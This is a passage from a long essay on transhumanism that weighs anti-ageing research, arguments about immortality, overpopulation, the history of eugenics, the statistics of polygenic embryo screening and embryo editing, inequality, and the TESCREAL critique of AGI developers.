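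NewLimit and Life Biosciences are pursuing the newest approach, reprogramming, which relies on genes active in embryos. In October 2026 Life Biosciences presented results from its first three patients, who have glaucoma, a disease that destroys the nerve cells linking eye and brain. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reports that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the three showed early signs of better vision. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), doctors inject a harmless virus carrying the genes into one eye, and the patient takes an antibiotic daily for eight weeks to switch the genes on. The signs of improvement came on day 56, near the end of that course, so nobody knows whether they will last. The trial will treat at most 18 people.

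This is an encouraging start, but scores on visual field tests vary from one sitting to the next and tend to improve with practice. With only three patients, either could explain the change. A treatment that restored sight would be valuable, but it would not show that doctors can rejuvenate a heart or a brain, let alone a whole body.

Claims about "biological age" need the most caution. Researchers can estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA or proteins in the blood, using programs called ageing clocks. Öz (2026) reports in *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* that a drug for lung disease lowered patients' apparent age on six such clocks. But illness can itself make blood look older, so a drug that treats the illness could lower the reading without slowing ageing. Pinnelli and colleagues warn that a lower reading doesn't mean a person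 has been rejuvenated or prove that their risk has fallen. They find much stronger evidence for exercise, sleep, a good diet and not smoking.

### Boredom

Even a successful drug would not settle whether people should want to live for several hundred years. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic argument that they should not. The essay is named after a play by Karel Čapek whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, takes an elixir that stops her ageing at 42. After three hundred years at that age, she feels only indifference and coldness, refuses another dose and dies.

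Williams did not think death harmless. He distinguished desires that a person has only on condition of staying alive, such as wanting a comfortable old age, from "categorical" desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see one's children grow up. Categorical desires give people a reason to go on living, so death is bad when it frustrates them. His argument against endless life uses the same idea:

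1. People have reason to go on living because of their categorical desires, which depend on their character.
2. If a person's character stays the same for ever, those desires will eventually run out, and life will become as tedious as Elina's.
3. If the character changes without limit, the person living in the distant future will not share the aims of the person living now.
4. In that case the person living now has no reason to want that future.
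5. So nobody has good reason to want to live for ever.

In "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994), the American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that Williams treated all pleasures as though they wore out. Some do, such as climbing a mountain to prove that one can. Others are repeatable, such as music, sex, good meals or prayer, and people can keep enjoying them indefinitely if they leave enough time between them. Fischer also denies that a changed character removes the reason to want a future. People expect to change a great deal between twenty and seventy, and they still want to reach seventy.

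Fischer's point about pleasures seems right, but Elina lacked purpose more than pleasure. Someone who enjoys dinner but has no projects left may not have much reason to want another century. His point about change is stronger. A woman of forty may have little reason to care who she will be at nine hundred, but she has good reason to want to be fifty, and at fifty she will have good reason to want to be sixty. If every stage gives her a reason to want the next one, she will never have a reason to stop living.

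Williams's argument is about a life that cannot end, but people who did not age would still die. In the worked example, half of all people would be dead within 693 years, and those who grew tired of life could refuse further treatment, as Elina did. Williams could answer that Elina was bored long before then. If so, his essay gives a reason to expect that many people would eventually want to die. That is a reason to let them die, but not to prevent everyone else from trying to live longer.

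Many people share some of his doubts. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of American adults said they would not want medical treatments that let them live to 120 or beyond, and 38 per cent said they would. Some of those who said no were probably imagining forty more years of frailty. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel expressed that worry in a 2014 essay, "Why I Hope to Die at 75". *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*, a 2025 reply, cites the growth of research on the biology of ageing since then. Because Emanuel objects to decline, his reasoning would favour a later age if a treatment postponed that decline.

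### Kass on mortality

Leon Kass, the physician who defended repugnance, wrote "L'Chaim and Its Limits" for *First Things* in 2001, taking his title from the Hebrew toast "to life". Kass grants that medicine should fight early death, but doubts that it should try to conquer ageing. He thinks that knowing their time is limited keeps people interested in what they do, makes them serious about using their time, sharpens their sense of beauty and love, and makes virtue possible, since nobody can nobly risk a life that cannot end. He also thinks that people who long for immortality usually want something that extra years would not provide, such as wholeness or closeness to God.

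Kass's arguments apply best to true immortality, but people who did not age could still die. They could be killed rescuing a neighbour from a fire, so courage would remain possible, though they might have more to lose. Someone with forty years left who takes a 1-in-10,000 risk of death gives up about a day and a half of expected life, while someone with a thousand years left gives up more than a month. Ageless people might therefore become very timid, which Kass could fairly count as a drawback of life without ageing.

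The argument about seriousness is less convincing. People feel far more urgency about exams, jobs, ageing parents and children who will soon leave home than about their own deaths fifty years away. American life expectancy has risen by about thirty years since 1900, and it would be hard to show that this has made Americans take their marriages or their work less seriously. Kass may be right to doubt that tennis players would enjoy playing a quarter more matches, but a retired player with healthy decades ahead could take up something else.

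Rejecting slower ageing would still leave Kass with a dilemma, which *Tragedy and delight* describes. Slowing ageing would greatly reduce illness at any given age, perhaps relieving as much suffering as antibiotics have, but it would also lengthen lives, possibly to a degree that many people find unnerving. Anyone who refuses the treatment because it lengthens lives also gives up the reduction in illness. Kass accepts treatments for cancer and dementia one at a time, so he would have to explain why it is wrong to delay both with one drug.

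De Grey agrees with Kass about where such a drug would lead. Some scientists had tried to reassure bioconservatives that research could lengthen human life by only about 30 per cent. Kass replied that modest success often leads to far more than anybody expected. De Grey thinks Kass was right, but he welcomes that outcome.

### The dragon

Nick Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005) is the best-known reply to arguments like these. A giant dragon demands ten thousand people every evening. Nobody can kill it, so the kingdom sends mainly old people and builds railways to carry them. Wise men argue that being eaten gives human life its meaning. Some scientists propose a missile, but they need years to win the king's support. The missile kills the dragon, and the king regrets the deaths of everyone who was eaten while the kingdom delayed.

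The dragon in Nick Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" stands for ageing. Bostrom thinks people praise mortality partly because they once had no choice about it, and that they should notice when this consolation becomes an excuse for not fighting ageing. Most deaths have causes linked to ageing, so if a treatment were possible and good, tens of millions of people would die for each year it was needlessly delayed.

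The fable makes it hard to call ageing good just because it is natural or familiar. It does not refute Kass, because in Bostrom's story the dragon contributes nothing and killing it changes nothing else in the kingdom, whereas ending ageing would change families, careers and the number of people on Earth. The fable also assumes that the missile can work. Nobody knows which of several expensive treatments for ageing would work, so the harm of delay is a reason to fund good trials like TAME, but it doesn't justify selling unproven treatments.

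### Crowding

Even if living longer would be better for each person, longer lives might together make the world worse. Whether a population without deaths would grow for ever depends on how many children people have, though critics often assume that it must. Suppose that nobody dies, starting with a generation of *N* people. If each couple has one child, the next generation has *N*/2 people, the one after that *N*/4, and so on. The total, *N* + *N*/2 + *N*/4 + …, approaches 2*N* but never exceeds it. If each couple has two children, every generation adds *N* people, so after ten more generations there would be 11*N*.

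The total stays finite whenever couples have fewer than two children on average. With 1.5 children per couple the limit is 4*N*, and with 1.9 it is 20*N*. One child per couple would at most double today's population of about eight billion, to sixteen billion. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s with ordinary death rates. Sixteen billion would put severe pressure on land and climate, but growth would be limited, not endless as people imagine.

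Even if people lived much longer, accidents would eventually limit the size of the population. A population stops growing when yearly deaths equal yearly births. If births hold steady, it settles at the number of births per year multiplied by the average lifespan. If the world continued to have about 130 million births a year and people lived 1,000 years on average, the population would settle at about 130 billion. Most of that growth would take many centuries, and delaying parenthood would spread it out further.

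The reassuring version rests on a weak assumption, that couples stop at one child. Couples in many rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, but they have only about twenty-five fertile years. If a treatment for ageing also preserved fertility, a couple who wanted one child per century could have ten in a thousand years, and the population would grow without limit. Growth depends on how many children people have over their whole lives, and nobody knows how many they would want in lives that long.

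In *New Methuselahs* (2018), the American philosopher John K. Davis concludes that life extension is good on balance and that governments should fund the research aggressively, but only with a plan to prevent overpopulation. Overpopulation is his main policy concern, so he would require people who took the treatment to limit how many children they had. He calls this "Forced Choice", because people would choose between a much longer life and having as many children as they want.

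Davis's policy is fairer than a general limit on births, since it restricts only those who add to the problem by not dying. Anyone who preferred a large family could have one and live an ordinary lifespan. Enforcing the policy would be ugly, however. If a couple had a child after agreeing not to, a government could fine them, but a rich couple might just pay. The obvious alternative is to stop their treatment, which would amount to letting them age and die for having a baby. A government could reduce such cases, but not eliminate them, by providing free contraception and letting people who never have children pass their allowance on to others. Countries would also need to agree on the policy, because population growth in any country that refused to join would affect the climate they all share.

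### Power that never retires

Death also takes powerful people out of their jobs. Reformers in Spain and China had more room to act after Franco and Mao died, and Elon Musk has warned that a society of very old people would stop changing its mind. There is some evidence for this in science. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin reported in 2019 that after an eminent life scientist died early, researchers who had never worked with that person published about 8 per cent more in the same field, and other scientists often cited the new work heavily. Wealth would add to the problem, because at a real return of 3 per cent a year, an untouched fortune grows about 19-fold in a century and nearly 370-fold in two.

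Democracies already have remedies for entrenched power and wealth that don't depend on anyone dying, such as fixed terms for judges, compulsory rotation of senior posts, and taxes on wealth as well as inheritance. If people lived much longer, democracies would have to use these remedies much more. Dictatorships are a harder problem because a dictator can abolish term limits. A dictator's death doesn't always end the regime, as North Korea's three generations of Kims show, but it at least creates an opening for change. An ageless tyrant would probably be the worst single consequence of ending ageing. But that would be a strange reason to let everyone else age, and a determined tyrant might get the treatment even if his government banned it for everyone else.

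### Unequal access to years

Davis divides people into those who would get life extension, those who want it but cannot afford it, and those who refuse it. He accepts that the second group would suffer, because an early death would seem worse to them when others were living for centuries. But he argues that this harm is usually smaller than the harm a ban would do to the first group by denying them extra years of life.

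If a hundred people out of a thousand could afford a treatment that adds fifty healthy years, a ban would deprive them of 5,000 years of life in total. The other nine hundred would gain no extra years from the ban, though it would spare them some envy and grief. Davis therefore prefers government subsidies that widen access to the treatment over a ban. Most people already reason this way about transplants, since few would abolish them just because there aren't enough organs for everyone.

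The comparison changes if the treatment harms those who go without. Doctors who rejuvenate the rich have less time to treat the poor, and a small group that kept its fortunes and offices for centuries could make everyone else's lives worse, not just shorter by comparison. Davis's sum doesn't include these harms unless somebody adds them. The harms are a reason for taxes, term limits and public provision, and support a ban only if a society proves unable to manage any of these.

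Whether access would be unequal also depends on the kind of treatment. Barzilai promotes metformin partly because it is among the cheapest drugs available, and he expects healthcare providers to save money if it delays several diseases at once. Governments could easily afford such a drug. If the treatment were a gene therapy that a surgeon had to inject separately into each organ, they would have to decide how much to spend on giving a few people additional centuries of life while others still died at sixty of treatable diseases.

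## Would enhancement bring inequality or a new eugenics?

A government that let only the rich buy longer lives could later pay for everyone to have them. Genetic advantages would be harder to even out, because parents who choose a child's genes also affect that child's descendants. Choosing genes also recalls eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word in 1883, wanted eugenics to spread like a religion. American states later sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000.

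### Julian Huxley and the question of descent

Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, was a eugenicist for most of his career. In a 1946 pamphlet on UNESCO's purpose, he conceded that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but he wanted UNESCO to have the question studied so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable". He became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959. He was not a Nazi sympathiser, and in *We Europeans* (1935) he and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon attacked the idea of pure races.

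Critics say that transhumanists have inherited the eugenics project and enlarged it. Torres argues that the old eugenicists wanted some groups within humanity to dominate others, while transhumanists like Thiel apparently want a new species. Max More replies that the modern movement coined its name without knowing of Huxley's essay, and that Huxley never developed the idea into a philosophy.

More's answer is about the word, but transhumanists could have inherited the idea without it. They also claim other precursors with similar views. J. B. S. Haldane, whom More counts among them, imagined in the 1920s that artificial wombs would let a small, carefully chosen group of men and women become the parents of the next generation.

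An idea's descent from eugenics does not make it false or wicked. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation partly to serve eugenics, but using correlations today does not imply support for it. The history is a reason to check whether an idea's present supporters repeat the old mistakes. The eugenicists ranked people on a single scale of worth, mistook the effects of poverty for bad heredity, and trusted officials to decide who should have children. Transhumanists who believe in morphological freedom reject that role for officials, but they could still make the other two mistakes.

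Transhumanists' current associations are better evidence about their ties to eugenics than the movement's origins. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025 on the genetic engineering of children. Several participants told Undark that a blogger known for writing about race and intelligence was there. The physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, told the meeting that future historians would single it out when they studied how humans "seized control of their own evolution as a species". No transhumanist organisation convened the meeting, and one guest's opinions do not show what the others believed. Still, the movement had to disown a neo-Nazi group in 2002, so it has reason to be careful about such associations.

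### Choosing the best child

Eugenicists decided for other people, so Torres's comparison does not fit adults who change their own bodies. It fits parents better, since they decide for their children. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" where parents could order what they wanted and no central authority would decide the future of the species. Agar gave the idea its usual name, liberal eugenics, in a 1998 paper. He argued that parents should be free to choose genes that help with music, just as they are free to give a child music lessons.

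Liberal eugenics removes state compulsion, the worst part of the old eugenics. But the officials who sterilised people were also wrong to judge that certain kinds of lives were not worth having, and parents acting freely can make the same judgement.

In 2001, Savulescu went further than Agar, arguing that parents have a duty to select. Under this principle, which he called procreative beneficence, people should choose, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life on the information available. He imagines a couple with two embryos, one of which has a higher risk of asthma. Most people would choose the other, because asthma tends to make life worse. Savulescu argues that the same reasoning applies to genes unrelated to disease, such as those that affect memory or intelligence. He would allow such selection even if it increased inequality. But he opposes enforcing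 the duty by law and would let doctors only advise and persuade.

The duty is odd because it benefits nobody in the usual sense. If the couple had picked the other embryo, the child they now have would not exist, so they have not made that child better off. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Savulescu must hold that parents should bring about the better of two lives even though the worse choice would wrong no one. Many people will think this a weaker reason than a duty to a particular child, and the cost and discomfort of IVF could easily outweigh it. The same problem weakens Habermas's complaint about designed children when parents only select an embryo, because they have not changed the child.

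A greater difficulty is that other people's prejudices partly determine which life is best. In a racist country, a lighter-skinned child can expect an easier life, so Savulescu's principle seems to imply that parents should prefer one. Savulescu could reply that reforming the country would be better, but a couple choosing an embryo this year can't wait for that. If most couples choose the same way, they reinforce the prejudice. The principle could therefore reproduce the old eugenicists' rankings without anyone intending it.

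### Disability and social pressure

The American bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that parents who reject an embryo because of a disability let one trait stand for the whole person. Philosophers call this the expressivist objection, because it holds that selection expresses a judgement on people who already live with the condition. That judgement is often mistaken. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, 54 per cent of people with serious and lasting disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent, far more than most outsiders would guess. Parents trying to choose "the best life" would therefore be relying on estimates that are too low.

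Defenders of selection reply that a choice need not express anything about other people. Women take folic acid to prevent spina bifida, and nobody thinks this insults people who have it. Asch could answer that folic acid keeps a future child healthy, while selection replaces one possible child with another. But couples who postpone having children until they have more money also end up with a different child, and this doesn't insult children born to poor parents. The objection is therefore weak when applied to individual parents, whose reasons vary.

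The objection is much stronger against public rules. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 forbids clinics to prefer an embryo with a known risk of serious disability over one without it. Deaf campaigners objected, since some deaf couples would welcome a deaf child. Parliament had made the judgement instead of the couple. Companies make a similar judgement when they choose which conditions to test for. The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine warns in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that a list of tested diseases creates a hierarchy among them, and that fewer births of people with a condition could mean less research and less clinical experience.

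The record on Down's syndrome is more reassuring. Life expectancy for Americans with the condition rose from about 25 years in 1983 to about 60, as prenatal testing became routine. Heart surgery and the closing of institutions explain much of the gain. Testing did not prevent that gain, although care could still get worse where very few children with the condition are born.

The objection that embryo screening stigmatises disability also has supporters with different politics. Asch, who supported it, defended abortion rights. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, makes the same objection and adds that screening erodes unconditional love.

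Social pressure can achieve much of what compulsion did. In the 1980s the Orthodox Church in Cyprus began to require couples to present a certificate of screening for thalassaemia, a severe inherited blood disease, before it would marry them. Carriers could still marry, and nearly all did, but most then used prenatal testing, and births of affected children fell almost to zero. The American sociologist Troy Duster had such programmes in mind when he warned in 1990 that eugenics could return by a back door of screening and treatment.

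Cypriot couples who refused the tests could still have children, unlike people who had been sterilised. Most people would also call the result a success, because thalassaemia can require transfusions for life. Pressure is more troubling when it concerns ordinary traits. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that screening companies push parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Savulescu's principle adds to the pressure, since couples who decline screening would be failing in a duty. Life and disability insurers could add financial pressure, because the American law that has barred health insurers and employers from genetic discrimination since 2008 does not cover them.

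### Embryo screening on sale

Embryo screening already lets anyone with enough money act on Savulescu's principle. Doctors have tested IVF embryos for single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis since the early 1990s. A newer service uses polygenic scores, which add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) lists four American firms that sell it: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight. These firms rank the embryos a couple already has and do not change their genes.

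Nucleus charges about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF and will compare up to 20 embryos (Komando, *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, 2026). It claims to cover about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict traits such as height and intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, 2026). Press reports in 2025 put Orchid's price at about $2,500 per embryo and Herasight's at up to $50,000. Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby", which is close to Savulescu's principle.

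Ball (2026) calls this business by its old name in a magazine column, *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*. The label is fair in Agar's sense, but whether the product works is a separate question that depends on some simple statistics.

### What a score can deliver

Suppose a score explains a share R² of the differences in IQ among unrelated people, and that IQ has a standard deviation σ of 15 points. The part of IQ that the score predicts then has a standard deviation of √R² × σ. Siblings differ less than strangers do, because they draw on the same two parents, and only half of the genetic variance lies within families. Among one couple's embryos, the predicted part therefore has a standard deviation of √(R²/2) × σ. If the couple picks the best of *n* embryos, the expected advantage over an average one is

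gain ≈ E × √(R²/2) × σ

where E is the expected value of the highest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten embryos E is 1.54. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives 4.9 per cent as the accuracy of an established IQ score. With R² = 0.05, the gain is 1.54 × 0.158 × 15, or about 3.7 points.

The Infinitesimal also argues that common variants explain at most about 14 per cent of differences in IQ within families, so choosing among ten embryos with even a perfect score of this kind would gain about 6 points. In September 2026 Nucleus announced a model that it says explains about 19 per cent.

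| Embryos | R² = 0.05 (older score) | R² = 0.14 (The Infinitesimal's ceiling) | R² = 0.19 (Nucleus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus puts the gain from choosing among ten embryos at 7.2 points, which matches the formula. The 14.3 points in the publicity are the expected gap between the best and worst embryos, which is twice what a couple could expect to gain by choosing the best one. Komando cites an outside analysis that puts the gain nearer 5 points, which implies an R² of about 0.09 by the same formula. The Infinitesimal's ceiling may be too low, since short IQ tests contain random errors that genes can't predict, but Nucleus's figure may also be too high.

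Real gains are lower than those in the table. Few couples have ten usable embryos, because doctors usually collect 10 to 20 eggs in a cycle and only a few of the resulting embryos survive long enough to transfer. The best embryo may also fail to implant. If each transfer has an even chance of producing a baby, couples who start with ten embryos and work down the ranking gain about 2.7 points on average instead of 3.7. Parents who select for several traits also gain less on each one, and giving four unrelated traits equal weight halves the expected gain on each.

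Polygenic scores are also less accurate outside the population they were derived from. Among strangers, a score partly reflects the advantage of having educated parents. A couple's embryos all share that advantage, so the score is less useful for choosing between them. Most of the data come from people of European ancestry, so predictions are worse for other couples. Environments also change, and Porneso remarks that a score for educational achievement derived from sixteenth-century women would predict nothing today.

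Even if the predicted average is accurate, an individual child's result depends heavily on chance. Siblings' IQs correlate at roughly 0.5. On that assumption, the top-scoring embryo of ten would grow up to have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling about 60 per cent of the time with the older score and about 70 per cent with Nucleus's. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an industry watchdog, found that Nucleus had not shown that it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest adult IQ, and recommended that the company change or drop several claims. Nucleus said it would appeal.

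### Screening for disease

The case for screening against disease is better, though relative reductions in risk can mislead. ASRM cites an estimate that screening could cut the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35 per cent. Since only 0.34 per cent of Americans have the disease, that would lower the absolute risk by 0.12 percentage points, or prevent one case for about every 830 children. The benefit can be much larger for more common diseases. It also depends on how parents use the scores. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) found in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* that avoiding only the riskiest embryos did little, but choosing the embryo with the lowest risk could cut the relative risk of some diseases by nearly half.

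A large relative reduction in risk can still mean a small change in a person's health. The Infinitesimal gives the example of severe obesity, which it defines as a body mass index above 40. Selecting from ten embryos might lower a child's index by about one point. That would halve, or nearly halve, the number of people above 40, because most of them are only just above it. But someone whose index falls from 41 to 40 has almost the same health problems as before. Cancer is different, since a person either has a tumour or does not.

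The companies have begun to publish tests of their disease scores. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* validated 17 scores, the best of which explained 21 per cent of the underlying susceptibility to type 2 diabetes. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* concludes from that work that the technology is ready. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025) tested nine more, and Nucleus's founder was a co-author.

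Such studies compare adult siblings, the right comparison for embryos of the same couple. But nobody has followed screened embryos into middle age, when most of these diseases appear, and nobody will be able to for decades. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* examined embryos from real testing cycles and found that choosing by breast cancer score instead of the usual grading of embryo quality typically changed the chosen embryo's score ranking by only 10 to 12 points.

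The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not offer polygenic screening of embryos outside supervised research, and that choosing traits such as intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. The European fertility society, ESHRE, supports geneticists who call clinical use unproven and unethical. These opinions do not bind American clinics, and no federal law forbids the screening. Britain permits embryo testing only for serious conditions that its regulator has approved. But the Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British couples were getting their embryos' genetic data from clinics and sending it to American firms.

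### Editing embryos

Selection can only find the best combination of two parents' genes, whereas editing could add variants that neither parent has. The only known attempt to produce edited children was in China, where He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had tried to alter to make them resistant to HIV. A court sent him to prison for three years.

Gene-editing tools have improved since the original Crispr method, which cuts both strands of DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. That repair can delete or scramble genetic code. Base editing changes single letters without cutting both strands. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) reports that researchers edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*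 (2026) attributes the advance to base editing.

It is still hard to check whether an embryo has been edited correctly. Editing often changes some of an embryo's cells and misses others, a condition called mosaicism. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so a clean result does not show that the remaining cells are free of errors. An error would pass to later generations.

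Few couples need editing to avoid disease, because most at risk can screen their embryos and transfer a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of couples certain to pass one of 19 single-gene disorders to every embryo. It found that editing might help with fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The number is larger elsewhere, with perhaps thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa certain to pass on sickle cell disease. At the Berkeley meeting, the biologist Max Berry, who co-founded the company Nucleostream, concluded that heritable editing "is only for enhancement" and said that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Berry's conclusion gives the critics' prediction some support, because if the medical market is tiny, investors will want a bigger one.

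For now, biology stands in the way of that market. According to Porneso, each inherited copy of a single variant might add between 0.1 and 1 millimetre to a person's height. Even if every edit added a full millimetre, five extra centimetres would take 50 edits. In one recent study of ordinary body cells, unintended insertions or deletions accompanied fewer than one edit in 500. At a rate of one in 500, 50 edits would carry nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such error. Most variants add much less than a millimetre, so a real attempt would need hundreds of edits, and scientists often do not know which variant in a group causes the effect. Editing embryos for higher intelligence would be at least as hard.

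Companies are still preparing for germline editing. When Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes outweigh the risks. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) says that Tie hopes to get around the federal prohibition by using state "Right to Try" laws. Legislators wrote most of those laws for gravely ill patients, so the laws are a poor fit for embryos.

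### Who would get ahead

D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. How much this matters depends on the kind of advantage. Some enhancements, like a drug that lets lawyers work longer hours, help people mainly by putting them ahead of others. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things "positional goods". Height is mostly positional, so subsidising it for the poor would only add to the waste. Resistance to infection helps everyone, while intelligence and memory are partly positional.

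Inequality is therefore a reason to discourage parents from buying height and to give everyone resistance to disease. Intelligence is the hard case, though the small gain now available should calm the argument. A 2018 analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by roughly one to five points. A couple who pay for IVF and genetic scoring of their embryos are buying, on average, about the same gain as a year of school, which governments already know how to provide for everyone.

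Transhumanists often reply that prices fall. Mobile phones fit this argument well. The first handset cost almost $4,000 in 1983, and there are now more subscriptions than people. Effective drug combinations for HIV fit it less well. They appeared in 1996 at more than $10,000 a year. Indian companies had cut the price to a few hundred dollars by 2003, but only about 2 per cent of the Africans who needed the drugs were receiving them. Some 30 million people worldwide take them today because governments and charities paid, but millions died in the meantime.

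IVF is the closest comparison for how embryo screening might spread, since screening depends on it. IVF began in 1978, and by 2023 it accounted for 2.6 per cent of American births. It needs skilled staff for every patient, so its price has not fallen as the price of phones has. Access depends more on public money. In Denmark, which pays for treatment, about one child in ten is born after assisted reproduction, including insemination. Embryo screening will probably also spread quickly where governments pay for it and slowly elsewhere.

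People born before embryo enhancement became affordable would be at a disadvantage for life, because they could not receive it after birth.

Whether the gap outlasted that generation would depend largely on whom people had children with. Suppose some families gain 3.7 points from selection in every generation. If their children have children with people from other families, each generation loses half of the accumulated advantage and gains another 3.7 points, so the advantage approaches 7.4 points but never exceeds it. If the families stop selecting, the advantage halves each generation and soon disappears. If they keep selecting and have children only with one another, the advantage isn't diluted and would reach 37 points after ten generations. In reality the gains would shrink as the useful variation ran out, unless editing supplied more. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the American biologist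 Lee Silver described the extreme case, in which a "GenRich" class eventually becomes a separate species from the "Naturals".

A permanent gap would therefore require large heritable gains, prices that stayed high for generations, and a class that rarely married outside itself. Large heritable gains do not exist yet. The other two conditions are more familiar, and rich people already tend to marry one another. People who had gained an advantage might also vote or lobby to keep it scarce. Governments cannot decently tell people whom to marry, but they can pay for access to enhancement, and the Danish example suggests that this works.

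## Is transhumanism distinct from the entrepreneurs' views?

Altman and Armstrong have invested in embryo companies and in efforts to extend life. Many critics regard such spending as transhumanism in practice. If these critics are right, objections to the entrepreneurs' beliefs also apply to the movement. Otherwise, someone could reject almost everything Musk or Thiel says about the future and still favour drugs that slow ageing.

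### The TESCREAL thesis

The best-known case that transhumanism and the entrepreneurs' views are the same is "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in the online journal First Monday by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Torres, the philosopher who wrote about Thiel's interview. They wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any mental task.

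Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the race to build artificial general intelligence to seven ideologies, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and settle the universe. Rationalists try to reason better, and their community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Effective altruists try to work out, often by calculation, how to do the most good. Longtermists think effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

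Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper, whose argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century, and the other six ideologies are closely connected to it.
2. The same people turn up in several of the groups, Musk and Altman among them.
3. Members expect technology to bring either paradise or catastrophe, and they think AGI will decide which.
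4. Many of them prize intelligence, as measured by IQ, much as the eugenicists did.
5. Billionaires who share these hopes have put tens of billions of dollars into them.
6. These ideologies therefore drive the race to AGI, though not everyone who works on it holds them.

The belief that AGI will bring paradise or catastrophe helps to explain why people who say it might kill everybody are building it. If a safe AGI would bring paradise and an unsafe one would end the world, the worst outcome is for somebody careless to build it first. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on racism and AI safety that adopts the thesis, argues that the threat of apocalypse has made believers keener to be first. Greed alone would not explain the warnings. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google are seeking profit but calls this "only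 part of the picture".

Torres found an email that Bostrom sent to the extropian list in the 1990s, which asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and included a racial slur. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email, though Torres complains that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Bostrom also listed as a threat to humanity's future the possibility that less gifted people would have more children, but he added that evolution was probably too slow for this to matter. This is serious evidence about one of transhumanism's most important writers, but we can infer much less from it about other transhumanists, and almost nothing about what Altman or Musk believes.

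Torres (2025) has since made the stronger claim, in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, that many Silicon Valley leaders look forward to digital beings replacing biological humans. The article's introduction mentions Thiel and Musk as adherents of this worldview. Yet in the essay on "digital eugenics" Torres writes that Thiel does not, as far as they can tell, favour replacing people with independent AI systems, and Musk says he opposes it.

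### The replies

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that the label is useful for outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to speed it up. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, because a medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and equal laws, and would need a name for what they share.

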